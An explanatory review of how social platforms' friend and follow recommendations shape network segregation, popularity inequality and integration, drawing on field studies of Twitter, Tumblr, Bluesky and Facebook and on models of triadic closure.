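# Platform nudges in who meets whom: long-run effects on segregation and fairness

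## What does a platform decide when it suggests whom to meet?

Link recommendation means suggesting that one user of a network connect with, follow or contact another. Facebook and LinkedIn do it through "People You May Know", dating apps show a stack of profiles, and Bluesky, a microblogging service, lets newcomers follow a ready-made list of accounts with one click. University housing offices do something similar when they assign two strangers to one room. The platform or university picks some of the people a person will come across, and that person decides which of them to befriend.

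Many online ties start with a platform's suggestion. LinkedIn's *(A Few) Key Lessons Learned Building Recommender Systems For Large-scale Social Networks* (2012), a set of conference slides, reported that more than half of the site's connections came from suggestions. In *Bootstrapping Social Networks*, Balduf, Sokoto and colleagues (2025) traced about 20% of all follow ties on Bluesky at the end of 2024 to "starter packs", ready-made lists of accounts to follow that the company had introduced only that June.

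People get job leads, advice and habits from their contacts, so it matters whom they know. Jackson (2021) argues in *Inequality's Economic and Social Roots* that group differences in education, employment, health, income and wealth persist because people's opportunities are closely tied to those of their peers. If early introductions shape later ties, a small change to those introductions could alter how groups mix for years, but the effect could also fade.

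### How a recommender makes its short list

In the textbook account, given in *A Survey of Link Recommendation for Social Networks* (2015), a platform estimates the value of every potential link, ranks the links by value, and recommends those at the top. No large site can practically do this for every pair of users, so large sites start with a smaller pool. According to Meta's *Facebook People You May Know AI system*, a public explanation updated in December 2024, Facebook first gathers profiles, such as friends of a user's friends or members of the same groups. It then scores each profile by how likely the user is to engage with it, puts the highest scores first, and removes profiles that may break its rules. Its predictions include whether the user will send a friend request and whether the other person will accept.

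Friends of friends dominate the pool of candidates because they account for most new friendships. Backstrom and Leskovec (2010), in *Supervised Random Walks*, studied the Facebook network of Iceland, some 174,000 people or 55% of the population, and found that 92% of new friendships joined two people who already had a friend in common. Network researchers call it triadic closure when two people who share a contact form a tie of their own. Until they do, the three people make up an open triad. Backstrom and Leskovec could drop every candidate with fewer than four mutual friends and lose practically no accuracy. The 92% partly reflects whom Facebook had suggested, though, because the site was already recommending friends at the time, and Backstrom and Leskovec attribute a significant fraction of new friendships to those recommendations.

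The platform then ranks the candidates. *Scaling Graph Neural Networks for Friend Recommendation* (Utushkin, Ovsiannikov and D'yakonov, 2026) describes this stage at VK, a Russian social network whose friendship graph has 194 million users and 28 billion ties. The model learns from past suggestions, counting those that led to a friendship as successes and those the user ignored or hid as failures. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, profile information alone (age, gender and number of friends) scored 0.52, position in the network alone scored 0.60, and the two together scored 0.63. In a two-week trial on live traffic, adding the model's score to the existing ranker raised friend additions from recommendations by 16%. The candidate pool did not change, so reordering the suggestions was enough to produce more ties.

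In *PAIR*, Shangguan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe a LinkedIn product that recommends the profiles of paying subscribers. The first stage narrows the field to about 100 people, and a ranker then picks four of them. The ranker never scores anyone the first stage leaves out, so the first stage's criteria matter a great deal. LinkedIn's older method favoured people with similar profiles, so it showed engineers to engineers, although an engineer looking for a job mostly clicks on recruiters. When the company trained the first stage on clicks instead, the click-through rate rose by 7.5%.

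For a site like Facebook, where both people must agree, the chance that a recommendation produces a tie is a product of three factors:

chance of a tie = chance of being shown × chance of a request, once shown × chance of acceptance, once requested

The platform sets the first factor. Fairness researchers add up this factor for each person and call the total exposure. It measures how often the person appears in other people's recommendations, with more weight for higher places. If half as many users look at the fourth place as at the first, someone who comes fourth in twenty lists has the same exposure as someone who comes first in ten.

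Users determine the other two factors, but the platform observes them only through the first. As Shangguan and colleagues note, clicks exist only for people whom the system has shown. A recommender trained on its own record therefore learns which of its earlier picks users preferred, but nothing about the people it never picked. This is one half of a feedback loop, in which recommendations change the network and the changed network shapes the next recommendations.

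### Seventy blue people and thirty green

The measures are easier to define with a small invented population of 70 blue people and 30 green people. They have 400 ties, of which 280 join two blue people, 60 join two green people, and 60 are cross-group ties. The colours could stand for gender, ethnicity, social class or field of study.

Integration is the share of all ties that are cross-group, here 60 out of 400, or 15%. If ties formed at random, integration would be about 42%, because 70 × 30 = 2,100 of the 4,950 possible pairs among 100 people are cross-group. The population's 15% is far below this baseline, so it shows strong homophily, which is the tendency of ties to join similar people more often than random mixing would.

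Degree is the number of ties a person has. Each blue-blue tie adds to the degree of two blue people and each cross-group tie adds to the degree of one, so the average degree of blue people is (2 × 280 + 60) / 70 = 8.9. The average for green people, the smaller group, is (2 × 60 + 60) / 30 = 6.0, so they have fewer ties per person as well as being separated from the larger group.

Now suppose someone replaces 60 of the blue-blue ties with cross-group ties. Blue people lose some connections and green people gain some, so both groups average exactly 8 connections. This removes the inequality in degree, but integration reaches only 30%, well short of 42%. The two measures diverge further under other arrangements of the same 400 ties.

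| Network | Blue-blue | Green-green | Cross-group | Integration | Average degree, blue | Average degree, green |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 280 | 60 | 60 | 15% | 8.9 | 6.0 |
| After replacing 60 ties | 220 | 60 | 120 | 30% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Random mixing (expected) | 195 | 35 | 170 | 42% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Two separate worlds | 280 | 120 | 0 | 0% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| No green-green ties | 230 | 0 | 170 | 42% | 9.0 | 5.7 |

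In the fourth row, the groups are equal in degree but have no contact with each other. In the last row, they mix as much as they would by chance, but green people are worse connected than they were at the start. Equality and integration are therefore different goals, and a policy that promotes one may have no effect on the other, or may harm it.

A single measure of integration also hides differences between and within groups. The same 60 cross-group ties make up a third of green people's connections but only a tenth of blue people's. The 15% figure also doesn't show who holds those ties. Every green person might have two, or three green people might have twenty each, leaving the other 27 with no blue contacts. The connection between the groups would then depend on three people. In *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation*, Abebe, Immorlica and colleagues (2022) use the share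 of cross-group ties, which they call bichromatic, as their main measure. They acknowledge that a network can score well on this measure and still be fragile, so they also compare how central each group is.

### Meeting and choosing

The 15% could have more than one cause. Blue people may prefer other blue people among those they have met, and the part of homophily that comes from this preference is called choice homophily. They may also meet other blue people more often, whatever they prefer, and the part that comes from this is called meeting bias.

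In the example, blue people end up with about one green contact in ten. A blue newcomer with no preference would get this result from a list of ten suggestions with nine blue people and one green. If the list instead held seven blue people and three green, in line with the population, the newcomer must have accepted green suggestions only about a quarter as often as blue ones. The finished network looks the same in both cases, but the remedy differs. If the cause is pure meeting bias, as in the first case, a list of seven and three is enough to raise the green share to 30%. If the cause is the newcomer's preference, the list already has that mix, and the platform would have to show about six green people in every ten to come near 30%.

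It is hard to tell from a finished network whether same-group ties come from people's preferences or from whom they had the chance to meet. *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (2024) lists ways in which such ties can arise even when nobody prefers their own group. People who like to connect with popular people will mostly find members of whichever group is already popular, and people who befriend their friends' friends choose from a circle that may already be mostly one group. *Homophily in preferences or meetings* (2022) tries to separate the two biases with a statistical model in which ties form one after another and each bias has its own parameters.

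A simpler clue comes from very small groups, where *Opportunity and choice in social networks* (2008) treats homophily as a sign of meeting bias. If only two of the hundred people were green, a random list of ten would show one of them the other about one time in ten, so they would seldom have the chance to act on a preference for green company. If tiny minorities still stick together, something other than chance is bringing them into contact. *Stochastic network formation and homophily* (2015) makes the same point about friendship models, in which members of small groups can meet each other at high rates only if meetings are biased.

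The largest attempt to divide the two comes from Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Social capital II*, who used the friendships of 70.3 million American Facebook users aged 25 to 44. People of above-median socioeconomic status have far more high-status friends than people below the median do. The researchers asked how much of that gap would close if low-status people made friends in the same kinds of settings as high-status people, and if their schools, workplaces and congregations had the same share of high-status members. The answer was 54%. The remaining 46% is what they call friending bias: low-status people befriend high-status people less often than high-status people do, even within groups of the same make-up. (Their term for the make-up of a group is "exposure", which has nothing to do with places in a recommendation list.)

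Chetty and colleagues say that the division between meeting and choosing depends on the level at which one measures, so the 46% should not be read as preference. A school may have a balanced intake and still teach its richer and poorer pupils in different classrooms. The lack of friendships between them then looks like choice in school-level data, though it results from their not meeting in class. Chetty and colleagues also find that the bias varies with the setting. Low-status people befriend high-status neighbours at a rate 17% below those neighbours' share of the area, while in religious groups the shortfall disappears. Members of religious groups show much more bias everywhere else, so the difference does not come from who joins.

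Some of what a platform's logs record as a user's choice is really a failure to meet, as when a suggestion sits so far down the list that the user never scrolls to it. The platform also influences choices through how it presents people. Bluesky's starter packs are an extreme case, because someone who presses "follow all" can follow as many as 150 accounts without looking at any of them, so meeting and choosing happen in one click. Most recommenders, like housing offices, mainly control who meets. Such recommenders leave users more choice than a starter pack does, and a housing office leaves still more, since it can make two students share a room but cannot make them friends.

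### Why arrival is the moment of greatest leverage

Established users can also meet people through their existing contacts, so a platform's suggestions compete with those introductions. Newcomers lack this alternative. A person with no connections cannot gain any through triadic closure (meeting the contacts of one's contacts), as *The Problem of Action at a Distance in Networks* (2014) observes, so the first tie has to come from somewhere else. The paper adds that hardly anyone starts with no connections. A child has parents from birth, and a new Facebook user often has friends from outside the site, some of whom never join it.

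Platforms have tried to import ties that users formed elsewhere. *Who Belongs Together* (2026) describes earlier research on Pinterest and Last.fm, where copying new users' connections from Facebook helped them settle in, although active users went on to form new ties on the site. The copied network keeps any homophily the original had.

Platforms make poor suggestions for newcomers who have no ties to copy. Utushkin and colleagues retrain VK's model only periodically, so for someone who joins between rounds of training, it falls back on the version that uses age, gender and number of friends, which scored 0.52. Newcomers therefore get suggestions based on crude demographic traits when they depend on suggestions most. Platforms can also rank suggestions by how active people are. *Beyond Personalization* (2019) reports that this worked better for engaging new users than ranking people by the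 strength of their connection to the newcomer. Such a rule sends each wave of newcomers to people who are already active and visible.

Newcomers may also be more likely than established users to accept recommended links, according to the 2018 survey *Social Network Fusion and Mining*. Bluesky's figures fit the idea that ties formed through an introduction can last, since 94% of the follows that Balduf and colleagues attribute to starter packs were still in place at the end of 2024. But the feature was then only six months old, and its use had risen steeply in the last two months, so many of those follows had had little time to lapse. Most people who used the "follow all" button in starter packs must also have had an account already, since at least 1.1 million used it and only about 60,000 joined Bluesky through a starter pack.

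Abebe and colleagues build the argument about leverage into a model. Each newcomer first makes a fixed number of initial friends, some from the same group and some from others, and then meets further friends through them. They reason that a university or platform has more influence over the first phase than the second, which depends on people's own contacts. Their intervention changes the mix of initial friends but not the number. For example, a newcomer who would have made four friends from the same group and one from another instead makes three and two.

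An initial nudge changes which people a newcomer is shown or assigned to, but leaves the newcomer free to form other ties. Reordering the first list of suggestions or mixing the intake of a dormitory counts, but limiting how many blue friends a blue person can keep does not. The model departs from this definition in one way, because its designer sets the ties themselves, whereas a real platform sets only the meetings. If newcomers accept cross-group suggestions less often than other suggestions, a platform has to change more than one suggestion to change one tie.

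### Grow, persist or fade

The nudge's long-run effect depends on which ties form afterward and on what one measures. Suppose newcomers bring 100 new ties to the example population, for a total of 500. Without a nudge, 15 of the new ties would cross groups, and integration would stay at 15%. The nudge replaces 20 same-group ties with cross-group ones, which raises integration to 95 out of 500, or 19%. The nudge then stops, and another 500 ties form over the following years.

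If those later ties cross groups at the old rate, the network ends up with 170 cross-group ties out of 1,000. The 20 extra ties remain, but the gain in integration shrinks from four percentage points to two because the network has grown. For the gain to hold at four points, the first 20 ties would have to lead to another 20, for example when a blue newcomer's green roommate introduces green friends. If they led to more than 20, the gain would grow. The long-run effect therefore depends on whether friends of friends tend to bring groups together or keep them apart, and researchers disagree about that.

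The answer can also differ between a person and the network. *Homophily and Long-Run Integration in Social Networks* (Bramoullé, Currarini and colleagues, 2012) studies a growing network in which newcomers meet some people at random, with a bias towards their own group, and others through the people they have just met. In the paper, long-run integration means that as a member ages, the mix of people who link to them comes to match that of the whole population. In the example, the blue share of a green person's circle would rise from one third to 70%. A network can have this property and still look segregated at any moment, because new members keep arriving and their first ties favour their own group.

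## What have link recommendations done to real networks?

The clearest field evidence comes from platforms switching a feature on or off. On 30 July 2010 Twitter launched "Who to Follow", a box beside the timeline that showed three suggested accounts, and within about a week every user had it. Su, Sharma and Goel (2016), in *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure*, compared the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after the rollout. New follows rose 22%, from 7.7 million a day to 9.5 million. Twitter released no other major product in those weeks, so the recommender probably caused most of the rise.

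### Popular accounts gained most

Accounts of every size gained followers faster than before. The rate rose by roughly 15% for accounts with fewer than 10,000 followers and by about 50% for those with 100,000 or more. The gap is far wider in absolute numbers. An account with 500 followers had been gaining about 1.5 a day, so a 15% increase added one extra follower every four or five days. An account with a million had been gaining about 1,000 a day, so a 50% increase added about 500 more a day.

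The share of new follows that went to accounts with at most 10,000 followers fell from 75% to 71%. But the total number of new follows had grown, so these accounts still gained roughly 6.7 million a day, up from 5.8 million. Whether the recommender helped or hurt them depends on whether we look at their number of followers or their share of the audience.

Su and colleagues found that Twitter recommended accounts roughly in proportion to their follower counts. They model a friend-of-friend recommender as two random steps, from a user to someone the user follows, and then to someone that person follows. An account with twice as many followers lies at the end of twice as many of these paths, so its chance of appearing is about d/E, where d is its number of followers and E is the number of follows in the whole network. They assume in the proof that follows are otherwise random, but Twitter's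 logs from October 2015 roughly match the result. Recommendations per follower differed by at most a factor of two between the smallest accounts and those with over ten million followers. The largest accounts received fewer per follower, probably because Twitter had started to rank them lower to add variety.

Growth from other sources was not proportional. Before the launch, accounts with 100 to 1,000 followers grew by about 0.3% a day and accounts with over a million by only 0.1%. If an account has x followers and gains g(x) a day without recommendations, and recommendations add c·x, then

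relative boost from recommendations = c·x / g(x)

This ratio rises with x whenever g(x) grows more slowly than x. Suppose, as Su and colleagues do for illustration, that recommendations add 0.05 percentage points to every account's daily growth rate. The smaller account's rate then rises from 0.3% to 0.35%, an increase of about 17%, and the larger one's from 0.1% to 0.15%, an increase of 50%. These increases are close to those that Twitter's users experienced.

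Users' own choices widened the gap further. In the 2015 data, they accepted suggestions of the most popular accounts more than three times as often as the average suggestion. The 2010 logs no longer existed, so it is hard to tell how much this preference contributed at the launch. Still, Twitter's recommender could favour popular accounts even if it showed them only in proportion to their following, so a rule holding exposure to that proportion would not have prevented this.

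The network's structure also changed slightly. The share of new follows that the other person eventually returned fell from 38% to 36%, since celebrities rarely follow their fans back. The share of new follows that closed a triangle rose from 72% to 75%, and the median number of triangles that a new follow closed rose from five to seven. These figures cover only a few weeks in 2010. Some of the extra follows would have formed later anyway, which such a short before-and-after comparison cannot show. Su and colleagues doubt that anyone can accurately estimate the long-term effect on a platform that has changed so much since.

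### More varied choices of more popular contacts

Research on Tumblr, a blogging site, seems at first to show the opposite. In *Evolution of Ego-networks in Social Media with Link Recommendations*, Aiello and Barbieri (2017) conclude that recommendations foster diversity. They studied almost 7 billion follows among 130 million Tumblr blogs, along with data from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where they could not see the recommendations. On Tumblr, they counted a follow as recommended if the user made it shortly after the site suggested the blog.

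Recommended follows on Tumblr went to popular blogs, much as they went to popular accounts on Twitter. The median blog that users followed after a recommendation had about ten times as many followers as the median blog they followed unprompted.

Aiello and Barbieri measured diversity as how much Tumblr users' choices differed from one another. They grouped people who had joined within 30 days of each other and had followed the same first few blogs in the same order, then compared which blog each person followed next. Their measure, normalized entropy, is 0 if everyone in a group picks the same blog and 1 if everyone picks a different one. Across about 25,000 groups, choices varied more among people whose next follow came from a recommendation than among people who found their next blog themselves.

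Suppose ten new Tumblr users have each followed the same two blogs. Without recommendations, eight of them might next follow the site's best-known photography blog, but with recommendations they might follow ten different blogs, all of them large. Aiello and Barbieri suggest that Tumblr's random reshuffling of its top suggestions each time a page loaded may explain the extra variety. However, people who click on suggestions may be more curious than people who ignore them, and matching the two groups on a few early follows cannot rule this out.

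More importantly, this kind of variety need not mean contact between groups. If ten blue newcomers followed ten different blue people, they would get the highest possible score. Aiello and Barbieri used no information about users' profiles, so their data cannot show whether recommendations raised or lowered integration. The data do support the idea that early introductions matter. Users on both sites built the core of their circles in their first month and first 50 to 100 links. They followed popular accounts early on and friends of friends later.

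### Why results differ between platforms

The algorithm is one reason, and an experiment at IBM isolates its effect best. Daly, Geyer and Millen (2010), in *The network effects of recommending social connections*, divided users of SocialBlue, the company's internal social network, into groups of about 600 and showed each group suggestions from only one of four recommenders. According to Su and colleagues' summary, the friend-of-friend recommender gave popular users disproportionate gains. Everyone used the same site and worked for the same company, so differences between the groups should mostly reflect the recommenders. *Make new friends, but keep the old* (2009), a field study of 3,000 users of a company network, found that recommenders based on existing ties suggested more people whom users already knew, and users responded better to those suggestions. Recommenders that match people by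 what they write are better at finding strangers. *Link recommendations* (2022) compared five recommenders in simulations and also found that only some favour popular users.

Tumblr mixed the two approaches by asking newcomers to choose topics at signup and recommending friends of friends as their networks grew. On Tumblr, 27% of recommended follows did not close a triangle, whereas nearly every recommendation on Twitter did.

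The effect of link recommendations also depends on the type of tie. Twitter and Tumblr users can follow a celebrity without permission, so an account can gain any number of followers. Facebook friendships require consent and are limited to 5,000 per person. Su and colleagues also cite evidence that the number of friends of friends on Facebook grows almost in line with the number of friends, whereas on Twitter it lags behind for popular accounts. If that lag is what slows the natural growth of popular accounts, a friend-of-friend recommender on Facebook should favour popular people less than Twitter's did.

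Finally, the studies use different baselines. Su and colleagues compare Twitter's total growth before and after the launch, so their comparison also captures any follows that recommendations displaced. Aiello and Barbieri compare recommended follows with unprompted ones made while the recommender was already running. The tenfold difference they found is between these two kinds of follow, so it doesn't measure how much Tumblr's recommender raised the popularity of users' contacts.

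### Lists made by users

Su and colleagues speculate that without algorithms, people might turn to ready-made lists of suggested accounts, which could favour the famous even more. Bluesky's starter packs come close to a test of this idea. Anyone can make one, so *Who Belongs Together* classes them as non-algorithmic recommendation.

By the end of 2024, only 6% of Bluesky's users appeared in any starter pack. Balduf and colleagues matched these users with unlisted users who had similar follower counts, account ages and levels of activity. Listed users gained 39% more new followers than their matches in the first week and 85% more over four weeks. People who made packs gained 117% more, and 99.9% of packs included their own maker. The 236 makers who left themselves out gained only 22% more.

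These percentages are probably too high. A famous journalist who has just moved from Twitter may have 50 followers on Bluesky, so the matching would pair her with an unknown person who also has 50. She is more likely than that person to get onto a list, and she would have gained followers faster even without one. Balduf and colleagues calculate that their conclusion would survive a hidden factor that made one member of a pair up to three times as likely to be listed, but fame could easily have a larger effect than that. The comparison between list makers who included themselves and those who didn't has a similar problem, because the second group is tiny and unusual.

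The top fifth of packs produced 97% of the follows that came from packs, and a single list of "pro-democracy accounts" produced 7 million. Accounts that appeared in many packs were already more popular than others before the feature existed, and their lead grew afterward. Some pack makers asked for money for a place in their packs. *The Rise of Bluesky* (2025) also reports that inequality in follower numbers rose strongly during the surge of users after the American election of November 2024. Packs were spreading quickly at the time, but the site was also growing quickly, so the timing alone cannot show how much of the inequality came from packs.

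Starter packs may have done little to connect communities. When Balduf and colleagues deleted the roughly 300 million pack follows from the network, the average number of accounts a user followed fell from 62 to 50, but the largest set of users who could all reach one another through chains of follows barely shrank, from 16.61 to 16.58 million. They infer that packs strengthened existing communities instead of connecting them. This test is weak, because a few follows in each direction are enough to join two communities into one such set. Packs could have doubled the number of ties between communities without changing this measure. The people who used packs were also largely the same people who appeared in them, which fits the inference better.

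### Facebook's dispute with Google

None of the studies described so far measured homophily, and the longest tracked users' response to a new feature for only a few months. *Socializing Alone* (Enikolopov, Petrova and colleagues, 2026) examined a change in early introductions on Facebook and looked for effects up to a decade later.

Before November 2010, people joining Facebook could enter their email login, and the site would find their contacts who already had accounts and let them connect with all of them in one click. That month, Google stopped Facebook from importing Gmail contacts because it wanted Facebook to share its data in return. People with Yahoo or Hotmail addresses could still import their contacts. In April 2012, Facebook replaced email import with algorithmic suggestions.

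For about seventeen months, two acquaintances who both used Gmail were less likely to find each other when one of them joined, but they could still search by name. The dispute therefore worked like an initial nudge, although nobody intended it to affect how groups mixed.

Enikolopov and colleagues had no data on individual friendships, so they studied pairs of American counties. They used Google searches for each email service to measure its popularity in each county. For each pair, they multiplied Gmail's popularity in one county by its popularity in the other, then subtracted the average of the same products for Yahoo and Hotmail. The result is an estimate of how much the dispute obstructed new ties between the two counties.

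They then scored how alike any two counties were on twelve characteristics, including race, education, income, age and voting. For each county, they calculated the average obstruction with the third of counties least like it and subtracted the average obstruction with the third most like it. They call the difference the homophily shock. If Gmail was especially common in places unlike a given county, the ties that county lost to the dispute were mostly with dissimilar places. This was true of Blount County, Alabama, the paper's example, so the dispute should have made its ties more homophilous. Every estimate controls for the same difference, measured over the year and a half before the dispute, so that the results depend on how Gmail's popularity changed.

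The effect on the network lasted. Counties with a shock one standard deviation larger had online homophily 0.31 standard deviations higher in 2016 and again in 2020, eight years after Facebook had abandoned email import. Because these figures are in standard deviations, they show that counties largely kept their relative positions, but the absolute gap could have narrowed or widened. The total number of Facebook ties did not change detectably. Enikolopov and Petrova (2025), in *Homophily, Social Capital, and Social Trust*, argue that friend suggestions get too little attention compared with news feed algorithms.

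The dispute probably affected weak ties most, since people look up close friends by name. Weak ties can still matter, and Enikolopov and colleagues cite LinkedIn's randomised experiment on job mobility as an example.

In early 2016, people in counties where the shock was one standard deviation larger made 20% more visits to Facebook and spent 26% more minutes there. Their visits to Twitter, Instagram and Reddit were 10% lower, but their total time on social media was still 24% higher. Phone location data for 2019 showed 6.7% fewer visits to bars and restaurants in counties with a larger shock. There were also fewer visits to live sports events and amusement parks, but more to gyms and golf facilities, where people can more easily go alone. Visits to religious venues showed no clear difference.

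The paper's main result is that a one-standard-deviation increase in online homophily, rather than in the shock, reduces offline socializing by about 25%. Dividing 6.7% by 0.31 gives about 22%. Both figures depend on the assumption that the shock affected restaurant visits only by making ties more homophilous.

Cross-class friendship also declined. The researchers measured it as the share of high-status people among low-status people's Facebook friends, following Chetty and colleagues. This share was 0.17 standard deviations lower for each standard deviation of the shock. They interpret this as a weakening of ties between rich and poor within the county. But the measure, as they define it, does not require the high-status friends to live there. If the dispute steered people in a poor county toward friends in other poor counties, the measure would fall even if friendships between neighbours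 stayed the same.

### How far to trust the Facebook results

Counties with a large shock already differed from other counties before it. With controls only for population and earlier Gmail use, the estimated effect on homophily is 0.75. Adding controls for race, education, unemployment and voting lowers it to 0.36, and the full set of controls lowers it to 0.31. It is reassuring that the estimate is fairly stable after that first drop, but unmeasured characteristics could reduce it further.

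This worry is more serious with this design than it would be with random assignment. The email data cover whole media markets, so counties in the same market have the same Gmail figure. The main estimates compare counties within a market, where the shock differs only because the counties resemble different parts of the country. These differences in the shock therefore depend on the same demographic traits that could directly influence Facebook use or restaurant visits.

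Two checks support the paper's findings. A shock calculated from Gmail's popularity before the dispute did not predict later homophily, Facebook visits or cross-class friendship. The actual shock had no effect on how politically uniform counties were in the presidential elections from 2000 to 2012, but from 2016 onward, neighbours in high-shock counties became less likely to vote alike, as one would expect if distant friends had partly replaced local ones.

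The results also depend on what counts as a similar county. The main analysis compares the most similar third of counties with the least similar third. The researchers repeated it using halves, the top and bottom quarters, and a continuous scale. Each estimate below is the effect of one standard deviation of the shock, and italics mark estimates not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Thirds | Halves | Quarters | Continuous |
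|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online homophily, 2016 (standard deviations) | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Facebook visits | +20% | +13% | *+10%* | +12% |
| Bar and restaurant visits | −6.7% | −7.9% | *−3.6%* | −3.8% |
| Cross-class friendship (standard deviations) | −0.17 | *−0.07* | −0.10 | −0.07 |

The effect on homophily barely changes with the definition used, while the other effects shrink by about half under some definitions. The evidence that early introductions shaped Facebook's network for years is therefore stronger than the evidence that they reduced restaurant visits.

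Even the homophily result is based on similarity between counties rather than between individual friends. Enikolopov and colleagues count a friendship as homophilous if it joins two similar counties, so a friendship between a rich white Republican and a poor black Democrat would count if their counties had a similar make-up. The measure also leaves out friendships within a county, which are 44% of the total in an average county, so it would not show the effect of a platform that mixed groups within each town.

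## Do friend-of-friend suggestions mix groups or separate them?

Most link recommendation relies on triadic closure, so its effect on integration depends on which friends of friends people meet and which of them they accept. *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (Asikainen, Iñiguez and colleagues, 2018) concludes that closure amplifies homophily. The usual reasoning is that people's friends resemble them, so their friends' friends do too, and each new tie makes a circle more uniform. Abebe and colleagues conclude instead that closure works against homophily. They reason that two people who share a contact may have no tie because they are dissimilar, so a tie between them would often cross groups.

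### Two steps through a network

The simplest setting that Abebe and colleagues analyse is the stochastic block model. Two people have a tie with probability p if they are in the same group and q if they are in different groups, independently of other pairs. The network has homophily if p is larger than q.

Take two groups of equal size in a sparse network, where each person knows only a small fraction of the others. Everyone has about as many potential contacts in one group as in the other, so

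cross-group share of ties = q / (p + q)

To find a friend of a friend, take two steps: from a person to a contact, and from there to one of the contact's contacts. The two ends belong to different groups if exactly one of the steps crosses. The first step can cross and the second stay, or the other way round, and each of these has probability pq/(p + q)². Therefore

cross-group share of open triads = 2pq / (p + q)²

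With p = 0.04 and q = 0.01, 20% of existing ties are cross-group, and 32% of open triads would close with a cross-group tie. About 50% of random introductions would be cross-group. Closing open triads therefore raises the share of cross-group ties, but by less than random introductions would.

The 32% comes from two sources. Four in five of a blue person's contacts are blue, and because they know mostly blue people, they lead to a green person only 20% of the time. The other one in five are green, and because they know mostly green people, they lead to a green person 80% of the time. Each source contributes 16 percentage points, so the few cross-group ties lead to the other group as often as all the same-group ties combined.

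The same holds for other values of p and q. If x is the cross-group share of ties, the cross-group share of open triads is 2x(1 − x), which is larger than x whenever x is below one half and never exceeds one half. In the invented population of 70 blue and 30 green people, where integration is 15%, about 24% of open triads would be cross-group if ties within and between the colours were otherwise random. Among all pairs without a tie, 45% are cross-group.

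The explanation that unconnected friends of friends are probably dissimilar matters little in a sparse network, where leaving out pairs who already have a tie raises the cross-group share of triads only from 32% to 33%. It matters much more in a small, close-knit setting such as a school class. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, the cross-group share of ties is still 20%, but 65% of open triads are cross-group because most same-group pairs are already friends.

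### Compared with what?

Abebe and colleagues distinguish two effects of triadic closure that earlier work often conflated. The absolute effect is the change in integration when someone closes an open triad. The relative effect is the difference in integration between closing an open triad and adding some other tie instead.

They first prove (Theorem 2.1) that, for any number of large groups of equal or unequal size, closing a randomly chosen open triad raises integration if and only if the network has homophily. They then prove (Theorem 2.2) that, in a network with homophily, closure always raises integration less than adding a tie between two random people who do not yet have one.

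Random introductions are a demanding standard, though, because hardly anyone meets people that way. A third theorem (2.4) therefore compares closure with introductions that favour same-group pairs by some factor, γ. Closure does better if the network's own homophily is not too strong for that γ. For two equal groups, their inequality reduces to

closure mixes more if γ > (p² + q²) / 2pq

In the example, the right-hand side is about 2.1. A person there is four times as likely to know any given member of their own group as any given member of the other. Closure favours their own group by a factor of only about 2.1, so it passes on part of the network's bias.

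For a platform, it is more useful to compare friend-of-friend suggestions with the method it would otherwise use than with random strangers. If that method matches people by profile and favours same-group pairs threefold, suggesting friends of friends would mix the groups more. Friend-of-friend suggestions compare better when there are many groups and worse when group sizes are very unequal.

Abebe and colleagues also look at eigenvector centrality, a score that is higher for people whose contacts also score highly. When two groups differ in size, closing an open triad raises the smaller group's average centrality relative to the larger group's, again if and only if there is homophily. Closure also has favourable effects in their model of a growing network.

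### When people choose among friends of friends

In the block model, triads close regardless of people's preferences. Asikainen and colleagues let people choose whether to accept a new contact. Their model has a fixed number of people and ties. At each step, a randomly chosen person meets a friend of a friend with probability c and a random member of the population otherwise. The person accepts the new contact with probability s if the two belong to the same group and 1 − s if they do not. Anyone who accepts a contact drops one existing tie at random. People have no group preference when s = 1/2, and they prefer their own group when s is higher, which is called choice homophily.

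Asikainen and colleagues count friends of friends in the same way as the block model does, and they point out that closure without any preference could not maintain a network's existing homophily. In their model, people are as selective about friends of friends as they are about strangers, whereas Abebe and colleagues study a variant in which people keep the preference s among strangers but accept friends of friends regardless of group (s′ = 1/2).

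Applying the preference only to strangers reverses the effect of closure. Suppose the groups are equal in size and s is 0.7, so that people accept their own group 2.3 times as often as the other. Without closure, the network settles at 30% integration. If half of all meetings are with friends of friends, the equations give 25% when the preference applies to everyone and 39% when it applies only to strangers.

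Simple arithmetic confirms the 25% share of cross-group ties. If 75% of ties are within groups, a friend of a friend is in the person's own group 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). Half of meetings are with friends of friends, and the other half are random and within the group 50% of the time, so 56.25% of all meetings are within the group. People accept 70% of those and 30% of the rest, which produces three same-group ties for every cross-group tie and keeps the cross-group share at 25%.

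In the first case, closure replaces strangers with friends of friends, who are less likely than strangers to belong to the other group. Half of the strangers do. People apply the same preference to both, so integration has to fall. In the second case, closure narrows the pool in the same way, but the preference no longer applies to closing ties, which raises integration by more than the narrower pool lowers it. The benefit attributed to closure in the variant therefore comes from people being less selective. Abebe and colleagues defend their choice by defining triadic closure as the effect of the shared contact alone, regardless of group. Under that definition, a preference among friends of friends is extra homophily and should not count as part of closure.

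The definition is of limited use to a platform, which needs to know how users respond to the suggestions they see. The table below shows what share of accepted ties cross groups under different preferences, using the earlier network, where 20% of existing ties cross groups.

| How often users accept their own group, compared with the other | If the platform suggests friends of friends | If it suggests random people |
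|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 32% | 50% |
| 1.5 times as often | 24% | 40% |
| 1.9 times as often | 20% | 34% |
| 3 times as often | 14% | 25% |

Friend-of-friend suggestions raise integration when users' preference for their own group among friends of friends is below about 1.9, and lower it when that preference is stronger. Random suggestions would mix groups more at every level of preference.

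### Why history can matter

Asikainen and colleagues also used their model to estimate how much preference lies behind the homophily of real networks. For links among 1,224 American political blogs, they estimate an s of about 0.91 if closure plays no part, which means favouring one's own side roughly ten to one. In the extreme case where every link came from closure, an s of about 0.67, or two to one, would be enough. Both estimates assume that the network has settled and that bloggers are as partisan about friends of friends as about strangers. The fit shows how far closure could amplify a preference if this second assumption holds, but it doesn't test whether it does. In a phone network and on the music site Last.fm, accounting for closure slightly raised the estimate for men, the larger group.

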